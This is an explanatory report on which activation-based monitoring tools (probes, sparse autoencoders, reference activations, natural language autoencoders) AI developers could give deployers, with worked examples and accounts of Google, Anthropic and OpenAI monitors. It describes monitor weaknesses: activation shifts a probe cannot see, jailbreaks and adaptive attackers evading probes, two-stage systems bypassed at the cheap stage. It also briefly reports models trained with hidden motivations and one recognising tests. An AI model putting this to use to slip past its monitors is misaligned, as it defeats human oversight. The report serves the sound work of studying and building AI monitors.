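# What Internal-State Artifacts AI Developers Should Give Deployers for Monitoring

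## What the artifacts are and how a deployer would use them

Most companies that use large language models in their products run models that someone else trained. The developer (EU law says "provider") is the organisation that trains and supplies the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in a product or workflow. Deployers usually monitor a model's text, which includes the prompts, answers, tool calls and any written reasoning. A text monitor is a classifier or second language model that judges only this text. But a model also computes millions of intermediate numbers while producing each answer, and researchers have found ways to extract information from them. An internal-state artifact is anything derived from these numbers that a developer gives to others so they can read or check the model's inner computations.

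### Two deployers

A bank might download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (its weights) the developer has published. It trains the model further on its own correspondence and runs it as an agent that reads customers' messages, looks up accounts and prepares payments. With weight access, the bank's engineers can record every number the model computes on every message, but they don't know what the numbers mean. The developer has kept most of what would help them find out, including the training data, the results of its internal tests and the prompts on which the model misbehaved.

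The developer cannot see the bank's traffic. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), once people download a model, the developer has no central point from which to observe how they use or adapt it. The developer has only indirect signals, such as patterns of abuse on its own comparable API products.

An insurer that sends its customers' questions to a closed model through an API can only submit text and receive text. The model runs on the developer's servers, and only the developer can record its internal computations, so the insurer could not use even a perfect tool for monitoring them. The insurer also may not know exactly which model is answering. The checklist in *Silent Updates* (2026) includes whether a host reveals the underlying model version, the numerical format in which it runs the model, and a fixed identifier for each deployment.

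### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. After any layer, the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token.

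Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. A 1,000-token conversation therefore produces about 131 million numbers in the residual stream alone. The bank could store them, but it would need a way to condense them before anyone could act on them.

Looking at single positions in the vector doesn't help much, because none of the 4,096 positions has to mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and the matrices that interact with it to match, without changing the model's behavior. So two models can give the same answer to every prompt while a tool fitted to the activations of one produces nonsense on the other. Anything that works on activations therefore has to fit one particular set of weights, which a text monitor does not.

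### Linear probes

The simplest such tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts one property of a text, such as "this is a harmful request", from an activation. To make one, an engineer collects a few hundred labelled prompts, runs them through the model, records the activations at one layer and fits an ordinary logistic regression. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, writes the resulting score as

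$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

where x is the activation, w is a list of learned weights of the same length and b is a single offset. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the monitor raises a flag.

Suppose an activation has three numbers, and let w = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2), b = −1.5 and the threshold be 0. A request that produces the activation (2, −1, 0.5) scores 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 1.2, so the monitor flags it. A request that produces (0.5, 1, 0.2) scores 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.24 − 1.5 = −1.36 and passes.

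Adding 5 to the first number of that harmless activation and 8 to the second gives (5.5, 9, 0.2). The score is still −1.36 because the two changes cancel (0.8 × 5 = 0.5 × 8). Tsatsos explains that a probe responds only to movement along w, so movement perpendicular to w does not change the score. A probe for harmful requests can therefore miss that a model is in a very strange state if the state is strange only in a direction the probe does not measure.

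A probe for a model 4,096 numbers wide consists of 4,097 numbers, which take up about 16 kilobytes. Running it takes almost no extra compute, since the model already computes the activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than language-model monitors of comparable accuracy.

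Besides the 4,097 numbers, the deployer has to know which layer to read and how to combine the tokens, and researchers make these choices differently. Tsatsos averages over the last 8 tokens of the prompt. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) uses only the final token. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from probes that take every token into account, and consistently poor results from the last token. A bank that received a probe's weights without these instructions would compute plausible-looking scores that mean little.

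### How good is a monitor?

Two common measures of a monitor's accuracy are its false-positive rate and its AUC. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and it depends on the threshold. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that the monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

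A monitor can have a high AUC and still be hard to use. The probe design that McKenzie and colleagues chose had a mean AUC above 0.95 on their development datasets. But with the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, meaning conversations that might lead to significant harm. The best language-model monitor they tried caught 55%.

Suppose the bank's agent handles 100,000 messages a day and 20 of them are truly dangerous. The probe would catch about nine of the 20 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. That would be unworkable if each alarm blocked a payment, but quite reasonable if each alarm sent the message to a slower and better monitor, as McKenzie and colleagues recommend.

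### Sparse autoencoders

A probe has to be about something its maker thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a more general tool: a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, it has two halves:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

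The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list f(x), and the function σ sets nearly all of the list's entries to zero. The decoder builds an approximation of x from the remaining entries. Both are trained to make that approximation accurate while using few entries. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a set of SAEs that the Qwen team released for its own open-weight models. Its dictionary for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 64,000 features per layer, and the encoder keeps only the 50 or 100 strongest for each token.

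A deployer would attach the SAE to one layer, log the active features and look for ones that shouldn't be active. *Qwen-Scope* gives a small example of this kind of diagnosis. A model given an English prompt switched to Chinese partway through its answer. The Qwen team ranked the features by strength, found a Chinese-language feature near the top and suppressed it, and the Chinese text disappeared.

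To do this, the team had to know what the feature stood for, which the SAE's weights don't specify. A common way to find out is to collect the passages on which a feature is most active and have a strong language model write a short description of what they share. If the developer supplies a dictionary without descriptions, the deployer has to do this work. The SAE also reconstructs the model's activations only approximately, so a monitor that uses only features will miss whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

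SAEs are big. For a model 4,096 numbers wide, an SAE with 64,000 features needs about 0.54 billion numbers, since the encoder and the decoder each hold one vector per feature. The larger SAEs in *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), trained on Llama-3.1-8B, have 128,000 features and about 1.07 billion numbers, some 260,000 times as many as a probe. Each SAE covers only one position in the network. A set of 64,000-feature SAEs for all 36 layers of Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model has around 19 billion numbers, more than twice as many as the model itself. Google DeepMind (2025) trained over 1 trillion numbers for the whole Gemma Scope 2 suite.

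### Reference activations

A developer could provide reference activations instead of probes or SAEs, which compute something new from each activation. Reference activations are activations, or statistics of them, that the developer has recorded on a fixed set of inputs to give others a record of normal activations to compare against.

The usual statistics are the mean μ and the covariance Σ, which captures how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The deployer then measures how far a new activation lies from the mean, in units of normal variation. This is the Mahalanobis distance:

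$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

In the three-number model, suppose that activations on ordinary requests average (1, 0, 0.5), with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.5 and no correlations. The request that the probe flagged lies at a distance of 1.4, which is unremarkable, while the strange activation that the probe let through, (5.5, 9, 0.2), lies at a distance of 10. Each tool therefore misses a case that the other catches. The distance can detect problems that nobody has labelled, but it doesn't show what the problem is, and it may also be large for a harmless request on an unusual subject.

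In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly detectors on models they had trained to answer correctly when one group of names appeared in the prompt and to use a faulty rule of thumb when another group appeared. They fitted the detectors to easy, trusted examples of the correct behaviour, then checked whether the detectors could pick out the faulty behaviour on harder questions. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, especially arithmetic, but none worked across all models and tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUC was below 0.8 on every non-arithmetic dataset and often close to chance. The tasks and triggers were simple, so the result is discouraging for a bank with messier traffic.

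Recorded activations can also be used to check that a host is running the model it advertises. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the host send a compressed fingerprint of its activations along with the text. A verifier with a trusted copy of the model then runs the same text through it and compares the results. Two output tokens were enough to detect that a host had switched to a cheaper 4-bit version of the model, with an AUC above 0.999. The fingerprint shows that the activations fit the text, but not that the model generated it, since a dishonest host could write any text and fingerprint it afterwards. The insurer in the earlier example has no trusted copy of its closed model, so it would need the developer or an outside auditor to do the comparison.

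### Attribution baselines

Attribution methods measure how much each part of an input contributed to an output. The best-known formula is integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

F is the output of interest, for example the probability that the bank's agent approves a payment. The input is x, and x′ is a neutral input to compare it with, such as an all-black picture for an image model or a vector of zeros for a text model. The formula averages how sensitive the output is to the i-th number along the straight line from x′ to x, then multiplies that average by the change in the i-th number from x′ to x. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the whole change in the output.

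Attributions also depend on the choice of method and baseline, x′. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline x′ = (0, 0) and input x = (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit for the output, because x₁ is the smaller of the two along the line from x′ to x. An older method from the economics of cost sharing splits the credit equally. Neither is wrong, but a deployer can only usefully compare live attributions with a developer's record if both use the same method and the same baseline.

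The word "baseline" has two meanings here. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for x′. People who monitor models in production use it for a record of how much each feature normally contributes, which they compare with live contributions. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, the documentation for a monitoring service from Amazon's cloud business, gives a made-up example of the second kind. A college-admissions model gave most weight to SAT scores (0.70) and grades (0.50) in its training data and hardly any to class rank (0.05). In live use, class rank rises to 0.70, the highest weight, while SAT scores fall to 0.10. The service compares the two rankings with a measure that equals 1 when they match. In this example the measure is 0.69, and the service raises an alert whenever it is below 0.90.

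Google's manuals use "baseline" both ways. In Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression*, the baseline is a value the user specifies, such as the median length of a bike ride, while in Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift*, it comes from attributions on the training data. It is safer to call x′ the reference input and keep "attribution baseline" for the record of normal behaviour.

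Google's monitoring service accepts only models that work on tables, where each column has a name and a stable meaning. A language model's input has no such columns, and attribution baselines for language models are still a research topic. Johnston and colleagues included such baselines in their tests by estimating how much the balance between "Yes" and "No" shifts when parts of the model's internal activity are swapped out. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) assumes a situation much like the bank's, in which a recipient has the trained weights and a trusted set of normal examples but knows nothing about the training. The method then estimates whether a new input relies on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples. The recipient could assemble that trusted set without the developer's help, which weakens the case for asking the developer to supply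 it.

### Instruments, references, recipes and scores

Developers can give deployers four kinds of artifacts. An instrument, such as a probe or an SAE, converts an activation into a more useful form. A reference is a record to compare against. A recipe is the labelled data and training code that a deployer can use to make its own instrument. A score is a number or an alert that the developer computes on its own servers and sends to the deployer.

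| What the deployer receives | Kind | Rough size for a 4,096-wide model | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Instrument | 4,097 numbers | Weights, layer, rule for combining tokens, threshold |
| SAE | Instrument | 0.5 to 1.1 billion numbers per layer | Weights, descriptions of the features |
| Reference activations (mean and covariance) | Reference | About 17 million numbers per layer | Weights, the same layer and token rule |
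| Attribution baseline | Reference | One number per input or feature | Weights, attribution method, reference input |
| Labelled data and training code | Recipe | A few hundred examples or more | Weights, staff to fit and test the probe |
| Developer's score | Score | One number per request | API access, trust in the developer |

Everything in the table except the developer's score requires the weights. The insurer can use only that score, so it needs the developer to run a monitor and share the results, whichever files the developer publishes. The bank can use anything in the first five rows, but the developer can't compute a score for it without seeing its traffic.

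The advantage of the recipe over a finished instrument is that the bank can apply it to the model it runs, which is no longer the one it downloaded. Fine-tuning, the further training that the bank carried out, changes the model's weights or adds to them. LoRA, a popular low-cost version, leaves the original weights alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to each of the large ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a LoRA of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The bank may also quantize the model, storing each weight in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, to make it cheaper to run. Fine-tuning or quantization can shift the activations while the probe stays the same, and Duan calls the resulting loss of accuracy staleness.

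### Four answers and three questions

Developers could release probes and SAEs with the weights. They could instead keep these tools private, do the monitoring themselves and share only the results. They could supply only documents, such as model cards and legally required technical documentation. Or they could leave deployers to build their own monitors from the weights they already have.

Few authors address this question directly, so some positions have to be inferred from what organisations do. A developer that publishes a dictionary of features, or that runs probes on its own API traffic and keeps the probes private, has in effect taken a position, even if it has never given its reasons.

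The disagreement is about three questions. The first is whether reading activations catches anything that a good text monitor misses. If it rarely does, documents may be enough. The second is whether the artifacts still work after a deployer has fine-tuned the model. If they don't, the bank needs a recipe for building a probe, or its own engineers, more than it needs a finished probe. The third is how much handing over the artifacts would expose trade secrets and help people practise evading a published probe.

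## The case for releasing probes and feature dictionaries with the model

A full set of SAEs is expensive to train, but someone only has to train it once per model. If 500 companies run the same open-weight model, it would be wasteful for each to build its own feature dictionary, and few could. This is the main argument for asking developers to publish probes and SAEs alongside the weights.

### Why the developer should build them

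McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2, the suite of SAEs for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. Smaller efforts are still large by a bank's standards. The Qwen team used 0.5 billion tokens of its models' own pretraining text, according to Alibaba Cloud, part of the company that develops Qwen. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the activations of all 36 layers on that much text take up about 147 terabytes at two bytes per number. An outsider would also have to find similar text, because the Qwen team's is in-house data.

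Probes need very little computing power, so the developer's advantage over deployers is its collection of labelled failures. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines tested its open-weight model Inkling before release, using harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also searched for further problems. Such pairs are close to ideal for training a probe because the two prompts differ in little besides harmfulness. The bank in the earlier example would have to find its 20 dangerous messages a day among 100,000 before it could label them.

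A shared dictionary also lets deployers refer to the same features. The Chinese-language feature that the Qwen team suppressed is number 6159 in the team's dictionary, so two companies that notice a problem with it can compare their findings. If each company trained its own dictionary, the numbers would differ and the features might not match either.

Outsiders can also test whatever a developer publishes. A bank can run a public probe on last year's messages, and a university can try to fool it, so customers don't have to rely on the developer's account of how often the probe fails. Outside testing has already exposed a problem with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, by agarriga, describes a 2025 experiment by Heap and colleagues on the usual automated procedure for describing SAE features and scoring the descriptions.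 The procedure seemed to work just as well on models with random weights, which have learned nothing, as on trained models, so a good score doesn't prove that a dictionary has captured what a model learned.

The cost argument shows that one party should do the work, but not that it has to be the developer. He et al. trained the Llama Scope dictionaries for Meta's model without working for Meta. Deployers may not even need a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used the model's neurons as detectors. Inside a layer, each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Neurons need no extra training, and a language model can pick out the relevant ones from the passages that activate them. In open-weight models, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but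 usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The developer's labelled examples of failures are therefore harder to replace than its computing power.

### The two large SAE releases

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. The suite covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At each of three positions within a layer, a user can choose among four SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 262,000 features and come in two levels of sparsity. The suite also contains transcoders, which are similar to SAEs, but instead of approximating an activation, they use a few active features to predict the output of one part of a layer from its input. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the SAEs for finding features related to a model's behaviour and the transcoders for tracing how features in one layer cause features in later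 ones.

Every SAE for a pretrained model has a counterpart for the chat model, which is probably the one a bank would use. To make the chat versions, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from public datasets, had the Gemma models answer them, and continued training the original SAEs on the resulting conversations. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind had trained the chat SAEs on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, suspected that this missed features specific to conversations, and found that training on real answers gave better detectors.

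McDougall and colleagues tested the SAEs in two main ways. They replaced the model's activations with the SAE's approximations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They also checked whether a language model could use a feature's description to guess which passages would activate it. These tests help assess the dictionary's quality, although McDougall and colleagues note that researchers don't agree on a reliable measure of it. Neither test measures how many dangerous messages a feature catches or how many harmless ones it flags, which a bank would want to know.

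The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope*, from spring 2026, came closer to such a measurement. It consists of 14 groups of SAEs for seven models, again covering every layer. Six of the seven are base models, which have been pretrained but not trained as assistants. In most cases, a deployer of a Qwen chat model would have to hope that the base model's features carry over to the chat model.

To build a toxicity detector, the team took 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages, half toxic and half clean, and used 4,000 of them to select features. For each feature f in a layer, it calculated

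$$\Delta_f = \Pr(f \text{ active} \mid \text{toxic}) - \Pr(f \text{ active} \mid \text{clean})$$

where a feature counts as active if it is above zero on any token of the text. A feature that is active in 80% of toxic texts and 3% of clean ones scores 0.77. The detector keeps up to ten of the highest-scoring features and flags a text if any of them is active anywhere in it. There are no further weights to train, and an engineer can trace every flag to a particular feature and token.

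On the remaining 1,000 English texts, the best layer had an F1 score above 0.90 in both models tested. F1 combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Features selected on English text also worked well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. With only a tenth of the selection data, about 400 texts per language, the detector kept about 99% of its performance. A linear probe also needs only a few hundred examples, though, so using the dictionary doesn't much reduce the number of texts the bank has to label.

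An F1 of 0.90 is also less reassuring in production than it looks, because half of the test texts were toxic. A detector can get that score by catching 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. If 20 of the bank's 100,000 daily messages were toxic, such a detector would catch 18 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

The problem is worse for long texts, because a single active token triggers the rule. If a feature is mistakenly active on one token in 10,000, independently of the others, the rule would wrongly flag about 0.5% of 50-token comments but 39% of 5,000-token agent transcripts. The bank would need to use its own traffic to choose a threshold above zero.

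### Turning activations into text

Someone still has to interpret an SAE feature, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces readable text directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced NLAs in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two modified copies of a target model. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which an activation from the target model replaces one token's vector, and writes a short description. The second, the activation reconstructor, tries to reproduce the original activation from the description alone.

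The training goal is to minimise the reconstruction error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2$$

where h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it and AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to recover h. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when its description leads to a better reconstruction. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries of the text that had produced each activation. This was enough to recover 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations, and the reward training raised the figure to between 60 and 80%.

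The formula doesn't require the description to be true. In one example, the target model was writing a rhyme about a rabbit and a carrot, and the NLA's description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions tend to get the details wrong but the general theme right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

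NLAs have nonetheless been useful to Anthropic's own auditors. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions kept referring to a user whose first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. A deployer with the same NLA could have seen those descriptions but couldn't have traced the problem to its source without access to the training data.

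Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test, in which an automated auditor had to discover the hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one.

Anthropic published its code for training natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and several trained NLAs, all for other companies' open models. A reader's comment in a web discussion of *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists the models as Qwen 2.5 7B, two sizes of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring interpretability tools, hosts a demonstration and accepts NLAs trained by its users. In a smaller release in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) published a different tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers, also with a demonstration on an open Qwen model.

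The NLA release includes no NLAs for Claude, although Anthropic trained them for at least three Claude models. The verbalizer is a further-trained copy of the whole target model, so publishing one for Claude would come close to publishing Claude itself. A verbalizer also wouldn't help the insurer, which would have no activations to feed into it.

### Research tools or monitors?

The makers of these tools mostly don't offer them as monitors. Google's developer documentation, *Gemma Scope*, describes the suite as a toolkit researchers can use to analyse behaviour and debug problems such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. McDougall and colleagues list jailbreak detection among the open problems the suite might help solve. Alibaba Cloud presents Qwen-Scope as a way to improve models, for example by sorting training data, steering outputs and finding redundant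 benchmarks.

Anthropic says that NLAs take too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training, since they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 300 tokens per activation, an NLA would have to generate 300,000 tokens to describe every activation at one layer for a 1,000-token conversation. The bank could still use an NLA to examine a handful of tokens after a monitor that needs less compute raises an alarm.

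Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, which introduced the first Gemma Scope, also introduced ShieldGemma, a safety monitor for deployers that reads the text of prompts and responses and classifies harmful ones. Google published ShieldGemma's accuracy on its own test data and on two outside benchmarks, next to the scores of competing classifiers. The bank would need at least that much information about a tool that reads activations, and the three releases leave much of it for the bank to work out.

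| Release | What its makers tested | What the bank would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Reconstruction of activations; how well descriptions fit features | A choice of features for its own risks, alarm thresholds, error rates on its traffic |
| Qwen-Scope | Among other uses, toxicity detection with two of the seven models | A threshold suited to rare events and long texts, tests on chat models and on other risks |
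| NLAs | Reconstruction, case studies, audits of models | A rule for turning descriptions into alarms, error rates for that rule, computing power |

With all three, the bank must also find out for itself when the tool remains valid, for instance whether it still works on a fine-tuned or quantized model. They come with the support researchers need, such as tutorials, code and demonstrations. A bank would also want someone to tell it when a tool has stopped working and to supply a corrected version.

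### Google DeepMind's doubts about SAEs

The team behind Gemma Scope announced in March 2025, well before the second release, that it was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious tasks such as detecting deception, they should already do something that simpler methods couldn't. To test this, they tried to detect harmful requests, including some disguised with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. SAE-based detectors did worse than ordinary linear probes. Linear probes also did worse when they read the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information the task needed.

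Smith and colleagues didn't consider this result decisive on its own, but other groups had also got poor results when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and convincing successes were rare. The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field and that researchers had probably invested too much in them. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the whole effort to reverse-engineer AI systems rests on a flawed assumption.

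The team still found SAEs useful for debugging. SAE features showed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket, so a probe could have learned to detect brackets instead of harm. The bank could use a published dictionary to check its own training data for such differences, even if it never ran the dictionary on live traffic.

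*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, described the team's broader shift from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems on which it could measure progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognised when it was being tested, in which adding a vector to the activations had worked better than more complex methods. Gemma Scope 2 came out less than three weeks later.

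In the announcement, McDougall and colleagues acknowledge the lower priority but hope the suite will be useful to others anyway. They say they were encouraged by outside research using the first Gemma Scope. They were still interested in using SAEs to debug strange behaviour, but less interested in designing better ones. This position is reasonable and supports publishing dictionaries for research, but it gives a deployer little reason to rely on them for monitoring.

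Anthropic's interpretability team has similarly shifted its focus from fully explaining how models work towards research that could help with safety within 18 months, including monitors that read activations (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

### Ready-made probes

Google DeepMind's experiments support shipping probes more than shipping SAEs. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well linear probes detected harmful requests, and they expected that developers could already use them to monitor frontier models with little compute. Gemma Scope 2 contains over a trillion trained parameters but does not include a safety probe, which would have added a few thousand.

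Developers build such probes for their own use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring system. Developers that release open weights haven't made probes a standard part of the release. Thinking Machines' plan for safe releases includes widening access in stages and letting vetted researchers study a model's internals, but it doesn't mention probes or feature dictionaries for deployers. It points instead to gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of safety classifiers that OpenAI made by fine-tuning its own open-weight models. Like ShieldGemma, these classifiers monitor text.

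A useful release would need instructions for running the probe and error rates measured on data that resembles deployers' traffic, with a realistic ratio of harmful to harmless cases. The error rates would be the hardest part for the developer of an open-weight model to supply, because it has the labelled failures but not the deployers' traffic.

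## The case for the developer running the monitor and sharing only results

A developer that serves its model through an API can measure error rates on real traffic, because every request passes through its servers. It can also run a probe on those servers without sharing the probe or the weights. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all monitor activations in production, and the case for this arrangement comes mostly from their descriptions of their systems.

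On this view, the developer provides monitoring as a service. It trains the monitor, retrains it whenever the model changes, and acts on its alarms. Deployers get only the results, such as a blocked request, a warning or a score.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is hard because a request to exploit a vulnerability looks much like a request to test for one, and both look a bit like ordinary programming. The probes use only the activations for the prompt, taken from one layer in the middle of the model. This work informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

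The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. The simplest probe averages the scores it gives each token. Suppose harmful tokens score 4, harmless ones score −1, and an average above 0 raises an alarm. A 100-token prompt with 50 harmful tokens averages 1.5, so the probe catches it. If the same 50 tokens are in a 10,000-token prompt, the average falls to about −0.98 and the probe misses them. Attention probes, which learn to give some tokens more weight than others, instead raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Training on long prompts would have cost over ten times as much for similar results.

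Kramár and colleagues instead changed how the probe combines tokens. Their MultiMax probe passes each activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector y for each token j, and then computes

$$f(S) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

where S is the prompt and each v is a learned vector belonging to one of H "heads". Each head counts only the token that scores highest for it, so thousands of harmless tokens can't dilute the result.

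Taking the maximum score lets one stray token set off the alarm. The design that Kramár and colleagues eventually chose takes a weighted average over every ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. With equal weights and the scores above, a stray token scoring 4 among nine harmless ones gives an average of −0.5, while ten harmful tokens in a row give 4.

The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probes needed varied training data as well as the new designs. Results differed so much between training runs that it helped to train many copies and keep the best. Even then, the probes only partly solved the problems posed by multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, and they did little to stop attackers who adapted their prompts to evade them.

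A probe and a language model, Flash, had a lower error together than either did alone, although the error bars were wide. The combined system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below one threshold, flags it if the score is above a higher one, and sends anything in between to Flash. It achieved the lower error when Flash classified only 8% of prompts.

"Error" here is a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. This makes sense for a company with a huge number of harmless users. A bank might care more about missed attacks and prefer a lower threshold, but Google sets the threshold.

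### Anthropic's cheaper classifiers

Anthropic began with separate language models, called constitutional classifiers, that screen text for dangerous content. They are expensive, since using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether the main model's computations could do the same work (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). They generated about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. They used these prompts to train linear probes and a monitor that shares all of the main model's layers except the last, which they retrained to classify prompts as harmful or not. They compared both with separate classifiers of several sizes.

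| Monitor | Extra compute, as a share of the main model's | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over tokens | 0.1% | Below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe, moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe, after an added question | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
| Retrained final layer | 4.25% | About level with a separate classifier costing 25% |

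The compute figures for the averaging probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential. The moving-average probe handles long prompts by keeping a running score, in which each new token counts for half, and using the highest value that score reaches. The probe in the third row reads the activation at the end of an added question about whether the prompt is harmful.

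Cunningham and colleagues also used the cheap monitors to decide which prompts to send to an expensive one. The cost of such a system on harmless traffic is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where the two stages cost C₁ and C₂, and f is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second stage. If the first stage costs 0.1% of the main model's compute and sends 5% of prompts to a classifier as large as the main model, the total is 5.1%. In the tests, this arrangement cut the cost more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy.

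However, nobody had tried to fool these monitors. Cunningham and colleagues used prompts from red-teamers who had been attacking other classifiers on other Claude models. A two-stage system may also be easier to evade, since an attacker who gets past the first stage, which uses less compute, never faces the second.

Anthropic's later work kept the two-stage approach. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a system with a light first stage was about as robust as a single classifier judging whole exchanges and had 5.4 times less overhead. Combining linear probes with separate classifiers improved performance further.

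By December 2026, Anthropic was also basing some production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. In an update on the interpretability team's priorities, Lindsey cautions that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That seems right, given how often natural language autoencoders get details wrong.

### OpenAI's activation classifiers

OpenAI uses activation classifiers, a white-box technique, meaning one that examines a model's internals. It introduced them in July for Sol and Terra, two of the three models in the GPT-5.6 family (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026), and kept using them for Astra, the more capable model it released in September (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has no promising backup for monitoring its models' written reasoning and uses no other white-box techniques, which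 is wrong as a general statement.

The post may have been referring only to misalignment, where the model itself does something its user didn't want, and not to misuse by the user. But OpenAI also uses activation classifiers as the first layer of its internal monitoring for misalignment. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), they run on every token the model generates, and their alarms go to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The whole system takes roughly 20% as much compute as the model use it monitors. Since probes take so little compute, the investigators presumably account for most of that.

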